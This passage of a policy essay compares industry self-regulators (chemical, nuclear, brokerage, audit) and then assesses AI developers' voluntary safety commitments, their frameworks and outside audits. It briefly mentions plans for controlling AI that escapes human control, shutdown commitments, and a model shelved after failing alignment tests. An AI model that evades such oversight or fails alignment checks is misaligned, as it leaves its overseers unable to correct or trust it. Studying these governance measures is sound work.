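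If the code did reduce accidents but not pollution, the most likely reason is that safety saves firms money. A safer plant has lower insurance and legal costs, and its workers want to be safe. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think that much of the improvement comes from getting senior managers' attention, which a signed annual report and meetings with other chief executives might do. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and a firm might gain nothing by releasing less of a chemical that no law limited. The code may have worked where firms bore much of the harm themselves and failed where outsiders bore it, as in the fishery example.

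Any gain in safety may have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, fitted a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest the benefit was limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. The original estimate could also be wrong.

### Did outside auditors help?

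The association first tried to check members through a voluntary peer review, which began in 1996. It wasn't an audit and didn't look for breaches of regulations. Li and colleagues recount that in 1992 a campaign group called the Public Interest Research Group had telephoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about policies the code required them to disclose. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, two years into peer review, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information.

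By 2002 the code was also out of date. Government rules covered 75% of the activities it had originally required, up from 13% in 1988, according to an estimate cited in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The association announced a new system in 2002, and the industry pointed to this change when King and Lenox's findings attracted attention, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, every member had to hire an accredited auditor to inspect its headquarters and plants, with the first audits due by the end of 2007.

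Because the certification requirement began on a known date and applied only to members, researchers could compare how members and non-members changed. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) covers 1,136 plants over the same years and reports no significant effect on accidents.

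The accident result is weaker because serious accidents are rare. If 400 plants each have a 1.5% chance of one per year, there will be about six a year, and a reform that prevented one of them would be hard to distinguish from luck. Every plant in the sample has emissions, and they vary continuously, so a large effect on them would have been easier to see.

Certification made it harder for firms to lie about following the code, but it may have failed because the code still set no required level of emissions. Auditors checked that a firm had a system for setting goals and tracking progress, so a firm with modest goals and good paperwork could pass.

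King was more optimistic about the reforms and cited research showing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research appeared in 2005, just as compulsory certification was starting, so it can't show whether certification worked.

### Privacy seals

If a code attracts untrustworthy firms, its badge can mislead buyers even when membership doesn't change how any firm behaves. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found this among websites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe. Reputable companies had set up TRUSTe because they preferred private certification to the privacy rules the Federal Trade Commission was threatening. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe relied mainly on the sites' own descriptions of their practices. A rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong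 to a local Better Business Bureau, a business group that handles complaints.

Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness that neither users nor certifiers could easily observe, so he used the security firm SiteAdvisor's ratings for about half a million of the most popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave a new email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

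| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites that offer downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways and may be more likely to want a seal.

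These figures don't show that the seal made any site behave worse. But a shopper deciding whether to trust a site only needs to know whether sites with the seal are safer on average, and that average should reflect which sites chose to join, even though the same self-selection makes Responsible Care hard to evaluate. A regulator who wants to know whether a seal programme improves conduct would need a different study.

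The problem seems to have grown as TRUSTe expanded. SiteAdvisor later rated none of TRUSTe's 28 members from January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members from January 2006. Trusted early members may have given the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites then paid to use. TRUSTe had little reason to reject those sites because it earned a fee only for sites it certified. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

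TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as untrustworthy. It also said one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was never a member and two others had left. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The ratings also measured spam and spyware, whereas TRUSTe's rules dealt mainly with privacy policies. But SiteAdvisor would have made mistakes about uncertified sites too, so its errors explain the gap only if it rated TRUSTe's members more harshly.

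The evidence for BBBOnLine is weaker than the table suggests. Its advantage could be due to chance because the comparison includes only three untrustworthy sites, and it disappears among sites with downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine's closer checking was also slow. It had issued just 631 privacy seals and later closed the programme to new applicants.

In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) expects the same problem in any code that can't screen or punish its members. He points out that a firm can escape a voluntary code's penalties by leaving. Expulsion therefore deters only firms that value membership, and the more valuable membership is, the more it attracts firms that want only to be seen as members.

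### A more favourable case

The best results come from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Firms in any industry can adopt it, and outside auditors check those that do. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's review singles out two studies as the most systematic, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006). Both studies compared certified plants with others over time, using different methods, and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more. Potoski and Prakash took this as a sign that outside audits can make firms keep their commitments even if nobody publishes the audit results.

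Other research on the standard is less encouraging. Some early studies relied on surveys that asked managers to judge the results of a certification they had probably chosen themselves. A 2005 study by King and colleagues found that certification was evidence that a plant had an environmental management system, but not that its emissions were falling.

ISO 14001 seems to work, but Responsible Care's compulsory certification, which the chemical industry modelled on it, had no detectable effect. Plants that seek the ISO certificate may have already decided to improve, whereas Responsible Care required every member to certify, keen or not. If so, part of ISO 14001's apparent success is due to the kind of plant that adopts it. Another possible explanation is that by 2005 chemical plants had already made the improvements that a management system makes easy.

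Some codes carry no penalties of their own, but customers penalize firms that ignore them. Maurer argues in The Regulatory Review that private standards for food and fishing have succeeded because big buyers refuse to deal with suppliers that ignore them, and that most such standards depend on buyers of this kind. Losing a supermarket chain is a heavier penalty for a supplier than most trade associations could impose. These suppliers have to comply in practice, so the success of such standards is weak evidence about codes that firms can ignore without consequence.

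Where nobody penalizes firms for breaking a code, the evidence gives little reason to expect them to do more than is already in their interest. A code may still help them find profitable improvements, as it perhaps did with accidents, but there is much less evidence that it makes them spend money to protect outsiders. Most of the good evidence comes from one American industry, however, and King and Lenox could study it only because federal law forced its plants to report what they released. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries, where the public would have to rely on what members chose to report.

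## What have self-regulators with real penalties achieved?

Responsible Care's trade association never expelled a member. American nuclear operators, stockbrokers and auditors set up self-regulators with stronger penalties, under which an executive could lose a job, a broker a career or an audit firm its clients. The nuclear body has lasted 47 years and has a good record. The brokers' body has a mixed record, and Congress took oversight of public-company audits away from the auditors' body in 2002.

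### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated called for strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), having learned that one company's accident could hurt all the others. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, reports that companies cancelled 100 planned plants after the accident and that 32 years passed without a new licence.

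Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about the institute, that this shared danger made self-regulation work. An accident at the worst plant could close the best one, so every operator had a reason to care how the others behaved. The Price-Anderson Act also tied them together financially. If an accident does more damage than the plant's private insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay, which is why the blogger Devanney calls the plants one another's insurers. Like the bank failure at Thun, a meltdown hurts every member, however many there are.

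INPO writes its standards with its members, whose chief executives hold most of the seats on its board. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, written after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes INPO's inspections at that time. Every two years, a team of about 20 people studied a site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the site. A third of the team worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team watched crews handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and training. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it avoided the shortage of experts that government inspectorates often face.

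INPO gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Each year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40% to 50% got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant shutting down the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. In Claims Journal (2010), Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants.

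A poor grade also costs money, because the mutual company that insures plants against damage on their own sites charges less for sites with top grades. No operator has ever left INPO. A utility that did would have to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere, and could well lose its coverage.

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the plant stayed open until the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered it to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, which helped to force out several top executives responsible for the problems.

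The NRC still inspects plants itself. INPO says in its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, that it will make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a utility fails to report. But the NRC has sometimes relied on INPO to judge how well managers run a plant. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) says the NRC deferred to INPO's initiatives in the mid-1980s, after the agency had failed to find a measurable standard for good management and the industry had resisted intrusive inspections.

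### What the nuclear safety figures show

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in 1980 and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. According to INPO's chapter, the median for a similar measure was above 93% at the end of 2024, and workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents were close to record lows. Emergency shutdowns were at record lows for two years before rising in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO wants to halve the number of serious events from its 2021 level but admits this is proving difficult.

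Running time measures reliability more than safety, and more reliable reactors earn more money. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $960,000 a day, so one extra day of operation a year would cover its share of the budget. Operators would therefore have reason to support much of INPO's work even if they didn't care about the safety of people living nearby.

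Meltdowns are a better measure of safety, but they are very rare. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years without a major event before Three Mile Island, and American plants have since run for more than 4,000 without another meltdown. If the risk had never changed, the only meltdown in 4,400 reactor-years would have had a 1 in 11 chance of coming in the first 400. The record suggests that plants became safer but doesn't prove it.

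It is harder still to say how much of any improvement is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) credits NRC interventions with restoring a safety culture at several plants. INPO's own Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' teams (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026). Ownership changed too, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and the merging of plants into larger fleets were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time out of service.

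INPO and the NRC can also fail at the same time. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel reactor vessel. Lochbaum (2017) writes that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. INPO had been inspecting plants for two decades by then. The previous autumn, NRC inspectors had prepared an order to shut the plant down, but senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*.

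INPO keeps its grades from the public because it believes plant staff speak more frankly in private. So outsiders can't check whether the grades predicted failures like this one.

### Stockbrokers under government supervision

Stock exchanges policed their members before the United States had a securities regulator. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 kept this arrangement but placed it under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Coglianese, Keating and colleagues explain in *The Role of Government in Corporate Governance* that the law gives self-regulators primary responsibility for writing and enforcing rules, which must aim to prevent fraud and manipulation. In 1938 Congress extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange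 in 2007 to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and a broker that leaves it must also leave the business. Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry, and the SEC has to approve its rules (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA can fine members, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them for life. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

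Brokers know much less about one another's operations than nuclear operators do. FINRA's own staff examine firms, and other members learn mainly what the public learns. FINRA (2025) publishes all its formal penalties in a searchable database. The totals below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and the fines include illegal profits that members had to give up.

| Year | Disciplinary actions | Fines ($ million) | Repaid to customers ($ million) | Firms expelled | People barred |
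|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 808 | 60.7 | 25.2 | 2 | 246 |
| 2021 | 782 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 1 | 269 |
| 2022 | 743 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 7 | 227 |
| 2023 | 610 | 103.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 178 |
| 2024 | 730 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 4 | 182 |

FINRA's enforcement seems to have weakened in 2025. Quadrant Regulatory, whose count is narrower than FINRA's own, reports 431 actions, 22% fewer than in 2024. Fines rose 27% to $75 million, but only because of one $26 million fine. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the money FINRA ordered firms to repay customers fell 35%, to about $15 million.

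InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) cites one analysis that calls the 2025 figures a "significant reining-in" of enforcement, but it also reports complaints from executives of small firms that FINRA picks on them because they can't afford to fight back. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* offers more innocent explanations for the drop in cases: rising markets produce fewer complaints, there are fewer brokerage firms, and FINRA now seems to prefer correcting minor faults to punishing them. As with the stock exchanges' enforcement actions, the totals alone aren't enough to show which interpretation is right.

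Research that follows individual brokers is more informative. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) used the records of every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them, especially firms that already employed more offenders than usual.

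These figures imply that past offenders commit about 35% of new offences (7% × 5). FINRA can bar them from the industry but usually doesn't. Barring them all would be harsh, though. If 0.6% of advisers offend in a typical year, 3% of past offenders do, so a ban would end the careers of the 97% who would not have reoffended that year. As a middle course, FINRA has been able since 2022 to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside, much like the bond in the earlier model.

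The NASD's worst failure was closer to what DeMarzo and colleagues' theory predicts. In the early 1990s, prices on Nasdaq, the market that the NASD owned, moved in eighths of a dollar. Two outside academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found in 1994 that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never quoted an odd number of eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An extra eighth in that gap cost an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares $125. The NASD hadn't stopped its members from doing this, and the SEC then made it give seats on its board to representatives of the public.

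FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, although the SEC did too. Thomas points out that the SEC has compared self-regulation with other designs and consistently concluded that the gains in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh the risk of capture. But the SEC has a stake in this conclusion, because FINRA's $1.3 billion budget pays for work the SEC would otherwise have to do.

Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private body. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel, argued in court that the Constitution doesn't allow a private company to use government power this way. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to win on one point, and that FINRA could not expel it until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An expelled brokerage has to close at once, so a later appeal might not save it. The ruling makes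 expulsion, FINRA's heaviest penalty, depend more directly on the government, but it did not strike down FINRA's other powers.

### Why Congress replaced the auditors' system

Auditors check companies' accounts for investors, who rarely find out how careful the check was. After a series of scandals in the 1970s, the accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), began regulating auditors. Firms that audited public companies had to let other accountants review them every three years. A Public Oversight Board, which the profession paid for, monitored the system.

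According to *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005), reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers to see whether a firm had good quality controls and followed them, but they didn't redo any audits. The AICPA didn't let them test audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, which were probably the most likely to have gone wrong. Most firms chose another firm to review them, although two firms could not review each other.

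Late in 2001, the energy company Enron collapsed after concealing its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest audit firms. Deloitte, another of the five, was then completing a review of Andersen, and Andersen passed. The oversight board itself said that people had come to see the reviews as "clubby" and that some thought the AICPA and several of the big firms treated the board as a shield. In 2000, the profession had refused to pay for special reviews of whether firms were independent of their clients. The board could not make it pay, which is the budget problem that Reiffen and Robe identified.

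In May 2002, GAO's *The Accounting Profession* was still reporting on progress with recommendations to improve the system. Two months later, after another huge fraud, at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors replaced peer reviewers for firms that audit public companies. Auditors with only private clients still review one another.

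### Were the peer reviews worthless?

Hilary and Lennox tested the critics' claim using 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. If the reviews had given clients no useful information, they should not have affected which auditors clients hired. The table shows what happened in the year after each review.

| What the reviewer found | Firms | Average change in number of clients | Firms that gained clients | Firms that lost clients |
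|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant weakness | 453 | +3.5% | 13% | 6% |
| Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% | 14% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% | 5% | 29% |

Hilary and Lennox found no sign that clients were already leaving bad auditors in the year before the reviews, and clients reacted only to weaknesses that they couldn't have seen for themselves. Both findings suggest that clients left because of the reviews. Audit firms with clean reports were also less likely to have clients whom the SEC had accused of misleading investors.

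The reviews also seem to have avoided the adverse selection that undermined TRUSTe's seal. Nearly a third of the firms had no public clients and so had joined voluntarily, and these firms did better than average in their reviews. A likely reason is that the AICPA published the results, so a bad firm had more to lose by joining.

The study is weaker evidence about the firms that mattered most. Half of the firms in the sample had 25 staff or fewer, only seven were national, and Hilary and Lennox left out Andersen. Reviewers were also harsher on competitors, which Hilary and Lennox defined as pairs of firms that were near each other or both national. A firm could therefore improve its chances of a good report by choosing a reviewer from another part of the country. Teams appointed by the AICPA were also harsher than other reviewers, but they carried out only 14 of the reviews.

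Lukas Löhlein writes for LSE that people often describe the change from peer review to inspection by a public board as trading expertise for independence, since government inspectors may know less about auditing. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) compares the research on the two systems. One of the main studies, by Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman in 2010, found that clients did not respond to the board's reports the way they had to peer reviews. The law limits what clients can learn from those reports, because the board must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

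The inspections may still have improved the audits themselves. Some foreign governments used to keep the board's inspectors out, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. In a 2016 article, he found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and had clients that manipulated their earnings less. Clients seem to have learned more about which auditors to trust from peer review than from government inspections, but the threat of inspection gave auditors a stronger reason to do careful work.

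### Which conditions made the difference?

| | INPO | FINRA | Auditors' peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 companies | More than 3,000 firms | At least 1,000 firms, but five dominated |
| What members see of one another | Inspections by other members' staff, and every site's grade | Published penalties | Published opinions, and the papers of any firm they review |
| Who suffers when one member fails | The whole industry | Mainly that firm and its customers | That firm and investors; rivals may gain |
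| Can a firm leave? | In theory, but it could lose its insurance | Only by leaving the business | Only by giving up public clients |
| Government backstop | The NRC inspects plants and can close them | The SEC approves rules, hears appeals and can prosecute | The SEC oversaw the system but relied on the reviews |

The auditors' system had several of the features that people recommend. There were few leading firms, they could see one another's papers, and they could not easily leave. But they did not share the loss when one of them failed, so a firm that inspected a rival had little reason to act on what it found, which made the inspections less useful. No other utility gained from the accident at Three Mile Island, whereas so many clients left Andersen for its rivals after Enron that Hilary and Lennox had to exclude these moves from their figures. The law requires public companies to have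 an auditor, so a scandal sends clients to other firms without reducing the demand for audits.

A shared loss isn't enough by itself either. Oil companies also suffer together after a major spill, yet before 2010 their main standards body was the American Petroleum Institute, which was also their chief lobbyist. INPO, by contrast, does no lobbying, because it thinks promoting nuclear power would damage its credibility. Insiders told the Oil Spill Commission that the institute's safety standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. Europe had stricter regulators, so the institute's standards may not explain the whole difference.

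A small membership doesn't help much if firms can leave. In 2004, the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The banks badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

All three industries also had a government agency overseeing the self-regulator, so having one can't explain their different results. The results may depend more on what the agency could see. The NRC has its own inspectors at the plants that INPO inspects, so either body may notice what the other has missed. The SEC had no comparable inspectors inside audit firms and learned about their work mainly from the reviews it was supposed to check. Van Koten's model predicts trouble when the government can't see how much a self-regulator has done.

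With only three cases, we can't say how much each condition contributed, especially since the nuclear industry had nearly all of them. It also had an advantage missing from the table, because most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies and could share their methods without losing customers. INPO reports that operators have kept sharing since some of their markets opened to competition. But nuclear operators all sell the same electricity, so one that teaches a rival about pump maintenance gives away much less than a company whose product is its methods would.

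## How have AI companies' own safety commitments held up?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, don't yet have a body like INPO. Instead, they have made promises, some jointly to governments and some in each company's own policies. Hardly any of the joint promises came with a penalty for breaking them, and outsiders can check only a few of them.

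### What the companies have promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run a copy of the model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

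Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below an intolerable level. Four more companies signed later.

In September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them and set up a board committee to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI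 Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute post, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open.

The accord contained no dates, so the White House and the companies agreed on deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditor's work has no deadline, so a company could meet all of these deadlines before any audit takes place.

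The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France hosted in November 2026, is broader and vaguer. According to *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves each company room to decide when evaluation is appropriate. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that the signers set no shared limits on risk, and that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak.

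Even the list of signers has changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's page, dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are vaguer still. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland that September. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes ten principles, including that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always control it. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes several companies as signatories but says it is unclear whether the principles bind them. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the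 discussions, names participants but no signatories in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), and says the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

| Commitment | Companies | What outsiders can check | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | What companies publish about their testing and policies | None stated |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Whether a company has published a framework | None stated |
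| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Whether a company has hired an auditor and formed a committee, if it says so | None announced |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine or ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | The risks and test results that developers choose to publish | None stated |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others took part | Almost nothing | None stated |

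The promises that outsiders can check most easily cover procedures rather than results, a weakness they share with Responsible Care. But the September accord includes most of the leading American developers, and Malhotra and colleagues found that such broad participation reduces support for a law even when the programme is shallow.

### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all sixteen signers of the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and gave credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The seven original signers averaged 69%, the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, and Apple, the remaining signer, scored 13%.

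The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A company with excellent security that it never discusses would also score zero, so a zero doesn't prove that a company's security is bad. A detailed description of security could help a thief, but companies could publish an outside auditor's verdict without the details. Until they do, the public can't tell which companies are careful.

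The gap between the early and late signers is also hard to interpret because some later signers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not mainly developers of frontier models and may have had less to report. Companies score higher on every measure by writing about safety, which is useful for accountability but does not show that they are safe.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asks independent experts to grade companies more broadly. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025 covered eight developers and 35 indicators, including companies' risk assessments and their plans for controlling much more powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. These grades depend on the experts' views about what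 a good plan looks like, whereas the 2025 study measured companies against their own promises.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because a company either published a framework or didn't. By December 2025, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had found twelve companies with published frameworks, although twenty had signed the commitments.

Even a promise to publish can be hard to enforce. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model's safety document several weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had described the first release as experimental and said it was keeping its promises. Nobody had the authority to rule on whether the commitments covered an experimental release, and Google faced no penalty.

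### How companies have changed their own rules

Companies' own safety frameworks are more specific than the joint declarations, but companies can also amend them. The best-known firm promise was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures had not kept up with what the models could do.

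Anthropic narrowed one of those measures in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to its stricter security standard. The amended standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the guarantee itself. Under the new policy, it would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

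Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic as explaining that it no longer felt "unilateral commitments" made sense, given the rapid advance of AI, "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine. But the 2023 policy specified when Anthropic would have to stop, whereas the conditions in the new one depend on its leaders' judgment.

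Other companies had already made their promises conditional. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned more broadly that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy had included a similar clause since 2024, which the company extended in 2026.

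### Why a promise is expensive to keep alone

Mark argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose investors who would pay for the computers to train its next model. He reports that OpenAI responded to this competitive pressure by spending less time testing models before release.

To see how the pressure works, suppose two companies are each about to release a new model, and the models will earn 120 in total. If the companies release together, they earn 60 each. If one skips its safety tests and releases first, it earns 80 and the other earns 40. An untested model does harm worth 30 on average, of which its developer pays 5 through lawsuits and lost business. After deducting that 5, a company's earnings are as follows.

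| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 60 | 40 |
| Company skips the tests | 75 | 55 |

A company earns 15 more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn 55 each, although each would earn 60 if both tested. If one company promises unconditionally to test, it earns only 40 and raises its rival's earnings to 75. The rival still releases its model untested, so the promise prevents only half of the harm.

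A conditional promise can give a rival a reason to test. Suppose a company promises to test unless its rival skips testing, in which case it will skip too. The rival can no longer earn 75 by skipping while the company tests. It earns 60 if it tests and 55 if it skips, so it tests. OpenAI's clause could have this effect if rivals would lose something when OpenAI relaxed its rules.

But this only works if each company can see what the other is doing before it releases its own model. Otherwise, a company that wants to skip its tests can always say it suspects its rival of skipping them. An outside auditor whose findings both companies trusted would help, even if the public never saw the details.

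The companies would also have to want the tests. If they paid for none of the harm and testing cost each of them 1, each would earn 60 without tests and 59 with them. An agreement to test would then leave both worse off, so competition would no longer be the reason they didn't test.

### When companies have held back

Companies have sometimes given up sales for safety. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Delaying a flagship model is expensive in a competitive market, and no law required OpenAI to run those tests.

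It is hard to say how often this happens. OpenAI set the standard and judged its own model against it, and the public tends to hear when a company shelves an important product but not when it releases one that narrowly failed the company's standard. A model that doesn't behave as intended is also a poor product, so OpenAI's commercial interests may have favored the same decision as its safety rules. A better test of those rules would be a model that customers liked and that endangered only people other than its customers.

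Anthropic has let METR examine evidence that few outsiders ever see. METR published the following reviews in the autumn of 2026.

| Review | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
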